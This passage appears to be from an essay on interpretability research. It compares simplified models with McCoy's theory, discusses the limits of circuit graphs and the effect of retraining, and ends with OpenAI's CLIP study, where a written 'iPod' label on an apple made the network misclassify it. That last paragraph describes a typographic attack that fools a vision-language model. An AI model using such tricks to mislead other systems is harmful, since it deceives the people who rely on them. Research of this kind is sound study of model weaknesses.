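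Published results rarely allow a comparison between simplified models and theories like McCoy's, partly because the two predict different things. A simplified model predicts an answer for every input, so a single input can show that it is wrong. McCoy's theory predicts only differences between averages, which makes it harder to refute and less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. To compare them fairly, researchers could use both to predict which of two new inputs the network is more likely to get wrong.

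Accounts of internals have often had easy tests. The network that learned modular addition had so few possible inputs that little could surprise anyone. Anthropic's circuit graphs each describe one prompt, and researchers have to check separately whether the same circuit handles other prompts. (Rudin's interpretable models avoid the problem, because the model that people read is the one that makes the predictions.)

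Accounts of a model's behaviour or internals can fail when a company retrains it, much as Lucas warned that economic relationships can fail when a government changes its policy. McCoy's theory has an advantage because it starts from how the model was trained, so it at least suggests what retraining might change.

Looking inside a network is most useful when it suggests a test nobody would otherwise have thought of. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. They found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which suggested that writing could fool the network. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.
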